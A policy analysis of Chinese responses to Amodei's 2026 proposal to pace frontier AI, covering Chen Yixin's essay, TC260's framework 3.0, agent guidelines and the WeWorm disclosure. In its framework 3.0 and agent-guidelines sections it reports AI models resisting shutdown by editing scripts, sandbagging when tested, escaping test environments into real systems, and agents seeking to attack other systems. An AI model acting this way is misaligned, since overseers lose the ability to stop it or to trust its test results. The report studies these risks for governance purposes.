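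The warning could be true even if the motive were entirely commercial, and it can be checked against the July break-ins and tests of current models. Motive matters more where outsiders must rely on the company's word, for example on how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would reduce this reliance, but the Global Times's experts say little about them except that audits are expensive.

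Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gave a narrower and stronger version of the argument in the 14 September report. Xiao said that Amodei's remarks on China reflected several considerations, some of them commercial. Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers, so Anthropic gains if Chinese companies lose access to American models and technology. Xiao's argument does not assume that anyone invented the fear of extinction. It concerns the part of the essay where Anthropic's interest is most direct, and the measures against distillation are the clearest example. Liu's remarks were also more careful than their headline, and he warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

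American companies have used China before to get the policies they wanted from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Amodei shares their view of China but asks for regulation, so a general interest in frightening politicians about China does not explain his position very well.

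### Amodei's November essay and Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei partly answered the complaint that Anthropic was not following its own advice. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic was also holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. This wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, because it delays using each model to build the next.

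The effect of the training delay is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This differs from six weeks partly because of what is being measured. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed anywhere in a country or in the world. A company that delays one large training run still learns from its smaller experiments in the meantime, and its competitors don't wait.

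A critic in Beijing could fairly call a delay of two or three days a token gesture. The estimate is also consistent with Amodei's view that a company can achieve very little alone. The hold on general releases is harder to dismiss as public relations, since a company normally makes money by selling its best model. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge of the matter, wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points".

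The November essay also shows why it is hard to separate Anthropic's interests from its beliefs. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts the best recruits and customers, and its rivals then copy it. He writes that this works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this theory, commercial success is part of how Anthropic makes AI safer. He could sincerely believe this and be wrong, and the belief would still help Anthropic's business.

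### Whether safety rules would lock in the leaders

The second Chinese argument is that the rules for a slowdown would favour those already ahead. Zhang calls the proposal a way "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian, of Fudan University's China Institute, says that established companies can absorb the cost of more safety testing, outside audits and legal compliance, while newcomers would struggle. The Global Times calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry's established firms shape rules for their own benefit. It cites the economist George Stigler, who developed the theory, and the former White House adviser David Sacks, who had made the same accusation.

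Amodei has tried to meet this objection by supporting exemptions for small companies. Lawfare reports that he points to two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. A similar threshold would not exempt a large Chinese competitor such as Alibaba, whose revenue is far above it.

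The argument works better against some parts of the plan than others. Testing and auditing have fixed costs, which are hardest on the companies with the least money. A limit on capabilities would affect the leaders first, because a company a year behind could keep improving for a year before reaching it. An agreement that all companies slow down by the same proportion would roughly preserve the existing order. Amodei had not said in September which kind of limit he wanted, so the Chinese critics could reasonably suspect that he wanted one that suited him.

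His November outline for American legislation was more specific. Besides the pacing and embedded evaluators he had already proposed, he wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and a limit on how fast AI could be used to build better AI. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, and the government could block risky training. The Global Times had repeated media reports that the leading firms proposed regulation partly to avoid stricter government oversight. But a power to block training is about as strict as oversight gets, and it would apply mainly to companies like Anthropic. Those companies could still influence how officials used the power, which is how regulatory capture usually works.

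The charge is hardest to answer when it comes to open-weight models. Amodei's approach relies on developers being able to hold back or withdraw a model, so strict rules of this kind would be much harder on Chinese companies, which publish many of their best models, than on Anthropic. The US-based investor Chamath Palihapitiya drew the same conclusion, writing that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source".

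The Global Times supports its defence of open models with figures on their popularity. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the platform's spring report, ahead of the American share, and nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible US restrictions on them. These figures are good evidence that many people, including Americans, would lose something if the models disappeared, but they are not evidence on the question in dispute, which is whether publishing the weights of much more capable models would be safe.

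### Cooperation and chip controls

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology policy, thinks the plan contradicts itself. He says Amodei admits a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but asks in the same essay for restrictions to hold China back. The Global Times's summary is accurate on this point, as Amodei wrote that the measures could "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the following three to five years.

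Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead for reasons beyond his fear of Chinese military domination. Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) explains to Chinese readers that he thinks the United States could restrain itself, trusting China to do the same, and then find that China had not. He therefore thinks that any agreement would need strict verification, and that in the near term a global slowdown should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. In November he wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

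Rival states can compete and cooperate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons in the 1970s while each tried to outdo the other. China's commerce ministry took both approaches in its statement of 9 September, threatening "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation while offering constructive talks on the risks of AI.

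In practice, Amodei does not offer China much. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier computing power. A Chinese slowdown would help to protect China from an AI disaster. But under Amodei's second step, the American companies would slow down anyway, by as much as their lead allowed, so China would get some of that protection without slowing down. If China also slowed down, it would be accepting second place in a technology that Amodei says will decide the balance of military power. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and it is hard to imagine that China would cooperate.

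Chinese writers could cite a recent example of Washington restricting access to American AI. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June the US government demanded that Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. The episode makes Chinese suspicion of American security measures easier to understand. It fits less well with the theory that such measures exist for Anthropic's benefit, since the company lost the use of its own products.

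It is also unclear how well the export controls work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at roughly two to three months, down from an estimated 12 to 14, while the United States kept tightening its controls. The gap might have closed even faster without them, so the figures do not show that the controls failed. But they are a problem for Amodei's plan, because by his own reckoning a two-month lead would allow only about two months for alignment research, and he had hoped for an extra year or two. He would answer that the controls therefore need to be tighter.

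The Global Times goes further and says that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, but its editorial does not explain how. Researchers describe one possible mechanism in an article on Fudan University's site, warning that splitting the global AI community erodes the shared standards, benchmarks and evidence that safe governance needs. Chinese and American developers who can't compare results may repeat each other's mistakes. But slower Chinese progress would also mean fewer frontier systems that could go wrong, and the editorial does not weigh the two effects. It also overstates Amodei's position when it says he wants China outside global AI governance, because his third step is an attempt to bring China in, though on terms he would largely set.

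Some American critics accept that Anthropic is sincere but find fault with its reasoning about China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers and Amodei's posts to religious dogma, held without question or regard for contrary evidence. The Global Times makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic doesn't mean what it says. ChinAI's criticism may be more useful, because Anthropic could answer it with evidence that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says.

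### China's proposals for global AI governance

On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Xi Jinping was in New Delhi for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026) describes Xi's proposals at the summit. China would lead in setting up an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group's members, and would help other developing countries build their own abilities and benefit equally from new technologies. These plans fit into a larger one that Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025, when he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and called for global rules based on broad consensus.

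Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), a July editorial, explains the thinking behind this approach. It discusses a New York Times comparison in which Americans see advanced AI as something like nuclear weapons, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, a less risky technology that countries can share and sell. The editorial approves of the analogy but calls it imprecise. It criticises the American view for assuming that one country can be safe only by having a monopoly, so that another country's progress is always a loss.

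The comparison supports open release less than the editorial suggests, because open-weight models come without the supervision that applies to civil nuclear technology. Countries share that technology under licences and international inspection, and they do not publish everything a buyer would need to run a reactor unsupervised.

The proposals do address the fear that a few American companies will control a technology everyone needs. That fear extends beyond official propaganda. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that the most advanced AI should be available to everyone, openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He also expected AI to overtake him in his specialism within a year or so. He kept working on it because other companies would build the same models if he stopped,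 much the same reason American developers give for racing China.

The Chinese proposals do not address the main problem raised by the September warnings. The BRICS measures that Guo listed would spread AI to more countries, but none would limit models' capabilities or let outsiders check how developers trained them. An organisation that works by consensus could add such limits later only if its most reluctant important member agreed, and in September 2026 neither China nor the United States was willing to slow down.

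## The state security minister's essay on AI risks

On 13 September, the day before the Foreign Ministry complained about fear-mongering, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a signed essay on the risks of AI. His ministry spies abroad and looks for political threats at home. The essay appeared in a journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It was probably not a reply to Amodei, whose essay had come out only a day earlier. Chen's priorities were very different from Amodei's. He was mainly worried about what people might do with AI, and he wanted to contain the dangers without slowing development.

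*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the essay as a rare official article. The essay is unusual mainly for how much it says about AI. Chen had already written about cyber threats in the regulator's publications, and those articles help show which of his concerns are new.

### The six risks

Chen sorts the dangers into six categories. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, gives them in this order:

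1. AI threatens political security. China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and Chen says hostile forces are using faked audio and video, generated articles and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours.
2. AI makes hacking faster and cheaper, which puts China's critical infrastructure at risk.
3. AI helps foreign spies gather secrets, and some Chinese users give secrets away by entering sensitive material into foreign AI products.
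4. Countries that lead in AI use their advantage to hold others back, through export restrictions, control of technical standards and closed-source models.
5. AI disrupts the way society is governed. Opaque algorithms may amplify prejudice, nobody is clearly responsible for an automated decision, and the law keeps falling behind.
6. AI is changing warfare. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which armed forces used AI to combine intelligence, support decisions and identify targets.

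Chen uses "political security" mainly to mean the survival of Communist Party rule. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, describes it as the security of the country's political regime. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, highlights one of Chen's scenarios, in which a convincing fake involving a senior leader spreads quickly and sets off unrest.

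The order of the list probably reflects the work of Chen's ministry more than recent progress in AI. In an earlier article for the same journal, he had already warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what a population believes, and called internet rumours the most prevalent hazard, according to *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu). He had also raised the fourth category before. In September 2025 he called foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber technology industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, Jiang (2025) reported in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. In April 2026 he put foreign-backed subversion first among six threats to China as a whole, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). A minister whose job is to catch spies and subversives will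 naturally see AI as a tool for them, so the essay is fairly weak evidence of how the rest of the government ranks the risks.

Chen's naming of two American models is more clearly new. He presents Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He says some countries and organisations can now find vulnerabilities in bulk, automatically link them into an attack and complete complex hacking tasks. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

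Chinese experts had been discussing Mythos since Anthropic disclosed its existence in April. In June, Li (2026) described in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* its ability to find and exploit software flaws independently. Li, who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also worried about power concentrating in a few technology companies. In July, the Foreign Ministry also warned in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that AI was making cyberattacks easier. Other parts of the government therefore shared Chen's worry about hacking.

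### Loss of control and extinction

Thorbecke noted two days later that the essay does not mention human extinction. None of its six categories is headed "loss of control" either. The fifth, which covers opaque algorithms and automated decisions, comes closest, but Chen's concerns there are prejudice, privacy and legal responsibility.

In Chen's example of an agent risk, the wrong people control the agent, whereas the American warnings were about agents that nobody controls. JRJ's summary lists OpenClaw, by its Chinese nickname "lobster", among the spying and leaking risks. Chen warns that outsiders can remotely take over the permissions such a tool has on a device, and that it can leak its user's information.

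Chen could easily have included the fear of losing control of AI, because Xi Jinping had already addressed it in a speech. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control had to keep up with the technology, according to Xinhua. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), which introduces a French translation of Chen's essay, notes that Chen borrowed language from that speech. But Chen did not give loss of control its own category. This may be because it falls to other agencies, including the internet regulator, which published rules on the subject the same month.

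Chinese officials may also be confident that they could stop a rogue system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, suggests that Beijing could respond by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. The Chinese state can do these things more readily than most governments, and they might work against an agent running in a Chinese data centre, but they would do little about a copy of an open-weight model running abroad. A blackout would also become more expensive as businesses came to depend on agents, which the government is pressing them to do.

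### Chen's remedies

Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Lee lists the main parts as stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring, and more technology made in China.

The last of these would tend to speed up Chinese AI, which fits the essay's opening, where Chen makes the case for developing AI before he discusses its dangers. In the translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), he starts with eight points taken from Xi's statements. The first is that AI is a strategic technology and China must treat it as a strategic industry. The second is that the state should mobilise resources nationwide and China should become self-reliant, with innovation as the driving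 force and security as the "baseline requirement".

Some of his remedies might still help with a misbehaving agent. Monitoring that catches foreign hackers could also catch an AI system breaking into a network by itself, but censoring political rumours would not help. None of the remedies in Lee's summary involves developers checking a model's own behaviour before releasing it.

### Control and speed of adoption

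In an article published on 29 September, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans misread China when they look there for the same debate they are having at home. Lee cites Chen's essay as the clearest evidence.

According to Lee, Americans debate safety and speed, asking how fast frontier capabilities should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. They focus on the model and whether it might escape human oversight. In China, the main tension is between control and speed. Control means the Party's command over information, data and social order, and speed is largely how fast businesses and public services adopt AI.

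A chatbot that follows its developer's instructions perfectly and helps a dissident write a pamphlet would pass most American tests for loss of control, but the Chinese authorities would regard it as a serious failure. Lee writes that the most immediate constraint on Chinese developers is usually the risk of breaking rules, especially on politically sensitive content, which could lose them future business. Companies that might not survive the year find it hard to prioritise a distant catastrophe.

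Lee's reading also helps explain why a slowdown at the frontier had so little appeal in Beijing. A slowdown would not relieve Chen's first concern, because propagandists can make deepfakes with existing models. It would not help factories and hospitals adopt AI either, though they could keep installing current models. It would mainly affect the competition to build the strongest models, where Chinese leaders want to catch up.

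Lee also maps the two priorities onto the Chinese bureaucracy, adding that the fit is imperfect:

| Body | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage abroad, political security at home | Control |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Content rules, registration of algorithms, security assessments, labels on synthetic media | Control |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Helps to carry out the AI Plus adoption programme | Speed |
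| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Helps to carry out the AI Plus adoption programme | Speed |
| Local governments | Build computing infrastructure and show off adoption | Speed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Helped to issue trial rules for ethics reviews of research | Frontier risks |

The last row belongs to a smaller group, which also includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a number of academics. Its members have much the same worries as their American counterparts, but Lee thinks they have far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. The armed forces don't seem to favour restraint either. They made "intelligentization", the spread of AI through military operations, a formal objective in 2019, and Chen's sixth category similarly treats military AI as a contest China has to win.

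The groups are harder to tell apart because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* might be thinking of a model that deceives its developers, a factory accident or a threat to the Party. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* deals with this by using both English words. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, even when the phrases sound alike. Lee finds a similar ambiguity in Xi's calls for "human control" and asks whose control he means.

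### How far the two concerns overlap

The map usefully shows what each agency mostly does, but the evidence for two opposing camps is thin. Lee concedes that the industry ministry helped to issue the labelling rules and that every agency answers to the same Party leadership. The report that ChinAI translated had authors from both the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In a June essay on building the digital economy, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, Zhuang Rongwen, paired growth with protection against risk, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026). Chen's position is roughly the same. If the heads of the two main control agencies both want rapid development, the tension Lee describes may exist more within each agency than between them.

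Control and adoption can also reinforce each other, for example if police use AI to find dissidents. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* reports on a speech that Xi gave about the internet in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published a translation, says Xi appears to regard AI more as a means of controlling the Chinese internet than as a threat to that control. According to Cowhig, AI Plus covers policing and the governance of cyberspace.

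Some Chinese policy fits neither side, because it addresses ordinary product faults that a government might want to fix whatever it thought about the Party or about extinction. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that in July the authorities began to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for large models. It addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

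Fears about the technology itself have also been spreading to more senior officials for some time. An expert interviewed by China Media Project noted that a major Party decision had called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage on public safety, not on content. In the expert's view, leaders no longer saw AI as a public opinion problem they could leave to the internet regulator.

The best evidence against Lee's emphasis came after Lee's article. In November, *Qiushi* warned of a risk to human survival from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. On 1 December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) described safe and controllable AI as an increasingly important condition for high-quality development.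 The *Qiushi* article is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a marginal group in China worries about loss of control, but it may reflect only the journal's view, and Lee never claimed that the worry was absent. Lee seems right about what the party-state worries about first, but the frontier-risk group is probably listened to more than Lee's article suggests.

### WeWorm

A demonstration published five days before Chen's essay shows how political, criminal and AI risks can combine in one piece of software. Calif, the Californian security company in the case that Thorbecke presented as a model for sharing risks, had built a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The company named it WeWorm because it spread through WeChat, the app that more than a billion people use for messages, payments and more.

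Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm that took over a person's WeChat account through an incoming call, even if the victim did not answer. The attacker could then read and send messages as the victim, and call the victim's friends to take over their accounts as well. Calif tested the worm only on three of its own phones, but estimated that a real attack could compromise more than a billion phones or accounts. With the help of AI, its team found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif says this would previously have taken a larger team months.

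The disclosure went fairly smoothly, though with more friction than the short news reports suggest. Calif told Tencent about the flaw on 24 July, one day after its engineers learned of it. Calif's WeChat accounts were banned for the next four days. Tencent released updated apps on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that its attack no longer worked on any user. Only then did Calif publish, withholding the technical details and thanking Tencent for a successful collaboration.

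Tencent announced on 9 September that it had fixed the weaknesses, as The Star's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk* (2026) reported. It had no reason to believe that anyone had attacked its users, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. But it published no security advisory, and Calif would not say whether Tencent had removed the underlying flaw or only blocked the attack.

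Thorbecke connected the episode with the first two items on Chen's list. A foreign power with such a worm could send faked political messages from the accounts of people's friends, who are much more believable than strangers. It could also read private conversations, which is Chen's third risk. A swarm of agents like the one that escaped in July might use the same kind of flaw without any foreign power behind it. Tencent protected its users from all of these threats when it blocked the attack, so a Chinese official concerned only with political stability and an American researcher concerned only with rogue AI would both have wanted the repair.

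This makes software security a promising area for the two countries to cooperate on. Neither would have to slow AI development, and Calif itself argued that curbing it would be the wrong lesson, because AI also lets defenders find and fix flaws quickly. The two countries have less common ground on the models themselves. People directed the work on WeWorm, and Tencent could repair its own app. If an agent had built the worm against its developer's wishes, fixing WeChat would have left the agent free to look for another flaw.

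## China's official rules on AI escaping human control

Chen's essay barely touched on AI escaping human control, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose journal printed it, has covered the subject in its policy documents since 2024. On 14 September 2026, the day after the essay appeared, a standards committee working under the regulator's guidance published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, which is close to what Amodei had written two days earlier. However, the framework is voluntary for companies, and China's binding rules mostly cover other dangers.

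### The three versions of the framework

The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, part of China's national standards body. Its framework lists AI risks and recommends measures against them, and a new version has come out every September. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the framework as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think.

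The wording on loss of control has become more definite each year:

| Version | Released | Main wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Nobody can rule out that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
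| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, and its speed and direction may go beyond what humans can foresee and control |

The first two rows follow the summary in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The third row comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

The 2024 passage was about a hypothetical system, and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) found it listed among many other risks. The mention of a sudden leap, added in 2025, matters because a government that expects gradual progress can hope to see trouble first in weaker models, and a leap would remove that warning. Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. According to an expert commentary that the regulator later posted on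 its website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

Version 3.0 says that models and algorithms are already learning and optimising autonomously and improving themselves recursively, and that this calls for attention and vigilance. Zheng Nanning, an expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had warned that summer that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference.

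Amodei made the same observation and concluded that companies should slow down, but TC260 did not draw that conclusion. Its statement of principles makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", to be combined with preventing AI's risks. It also calls for research into agreed norms for handling catastrophic risks, and for prompt measures against anything that endangers human survival.

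### Misbehaving models in version 3.0

The most striking passages in version 3.0 come after the preface, in its list of risks. Under flaws inherent in models, the drafters include a model that breaks rules to finish a task, takes system privileges or outside resources without permission, deceives its testers, hides its abilities or refuses a user's instructions. They give examples from industry reports, without naming any company:

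- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better verdict.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, got out and broke into real systems outside.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. Doubts about the tests are a particular problem for rules that rely on testing.

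A later passage covers agents that are given a legitimate task and independently form the intention to attack other systems. The drafters think that severe cases could cause large-scale security incidents without warning. This worry differs from Chen's. Both texts were connected to the same regulator, so his silence on loss of control is weak evidence of what other Chinese officials thought.

The document is also fairly even-handed about open-weight models. It criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models as opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, but acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It still takes a side in the wider dispute by listing other countries' export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain.

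### Whether version 3.0 was a response to Amodei

TC260 published version 3.0 at the opening ceremony of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This was six days after Coxon announced his resignation, two days after Amodei's essay, and the same day that Guo Jiakun complained about fear-mongering. The timing makes the release look like part of the Chinese reply.

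The document was almost certainly not a response to the warnings. The previous version had also come out during cybersecurity week, so the date was probably fixed long before. The Chinese text is 48 pages long and the English translation about 80, and research institutes, companies and the regulator's own technical centre all worked on it, which is too much work for a weekend. Someone could have added the warning about self-acceleration late, but what Zheng had said a year earlier is enough to explain it. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was already reporting on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control.

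The drafters seem to have been responding to the July break-ins. Their third example, of models that escaped from a test and entered real systems to improve their scores, closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. If they had that case in mind, an American accident influenced Chinese policy within about two months, through published reports and without any official channel between the governments.

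State television made a connection with Amodei that is absent from the framework. In an interview about version 3.0, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter raised the American call to slow the training of large models. According to the heading above this part of the interview, China has always emphasised safety and development equally.

### How the framework becomes standards

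On the same programme, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said companies would follow the framework even though it isn't mandatory, because regulators can use it as a benchmark when supervising them and because following it earns more trust from customers. The first reason is probably the stronger one in China, where Lee found that developers worry about the commercial cost of getting into trouble with the authorities. But regulators still decide when to check a company against the framework and what to do if it falls short.

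In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft version 3.0, said that companies are supposed to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, admitted in the same report that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Catching a model that is hiding its abilities is much harder, so inspectors seem unlikely to do it reliably if those tests are still missing.

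TC260 makes the framework more specific through technical standards and practice guides. The organisations that wrote a January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI included government laboratories and state banks, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. These companies know how the systems work, but they are also helping to write the rules that regulators will apply to them. The Global Times's experts saw regulatory capture in Amodei's plan, and the same suspicion could apply here.

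Standards have lagged behind the frameworks. China published the final versions of its first national standards on AI security in 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that they dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The proposals cover areas such as security testing and how agents work together. The report is mostly about operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

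One or two years is quick for a technical standard, but even a standard finished on schedule could be too late if Amodei was right about how soon a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Some tests exist already. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry updated its AI safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and self-awareness in models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A benchmark can show that one model deceives its testers more often than another, but someone still has to decide how much deception should block a release.

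### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The internet regulator and other bodies jointly issued more practical guidelines on agents in May 2026, two months before the break-ins. The Reuters report in The Straits Times describes two main provisions. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

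The first provision covers the right abilities. A developer that had them all working in July would have noticed its agents leaving the test, cut their connection and repaired the damage. But the provision only requires companies to improve these abilities and sets no minimum level, so a company with very poor monitoring could comply by installing slightly better monitoring.

The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The phrase probably refers to an agent that goes wrong during a task. That risk is narrower than the power-seeking AI of the 2024 framework, but an ordinary business is much more likely to encounter it.

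Giving users the final say may be a strong protection against loss of control when there is a single important decision, such as a payment that someone can check before an agent sends it. It is much harder to supervise an agent that takes thousands of steps overnight, because people use such agents to avoid approving each step, and a user who approves a summary relies on the agent to have written it honestly. In July the agents were in a developer's test, so there was no ordinary user to ask.

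If a model will disable its own shutdown script, as in the examples in version 3.0, telling it to stop may not work. A user's final say therefore has to be backed by controls the model can't reach, such as a way to cut off its computing power or network access.

### Xi Jinping's speech and the planned AI law

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July gave these documents political backing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that it was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. He had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Two versions of the framework had already discussed the danger before the speech, so the concern seems to have reached Xi from experts and regulators. Two months after the speech, version 3.0 adopted almost the same words as Xi on human control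 in its principle on preventing loss of control.

Specialists disagree about what he meant. Arcesati thinks Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks could mean that he worries about flaws in how models are designed, but she finds no clear evidence that Chinese leaders are concerned about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. Like Lee, she finds the word "control" ambiguous, and adds that in Chinese policy it can also refer to cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's theory journal defined control broadly to include preserving human judgement and power.

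Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group has a simpler explanation for the new emphasis. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, the problem looks nearer, and Beijing has more to gain from appearing responsible abroad. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

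The concern appears to have been recent and not yet very strong. A major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In May 2026, an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders were considering AI safety but hadn't made up their minds about it. Xi's speech and version 3.0 suggest that their views had since changed, at least on whether the danger is real.

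The speech also called for new AI laws and regulations, and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted that this would soon mean more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

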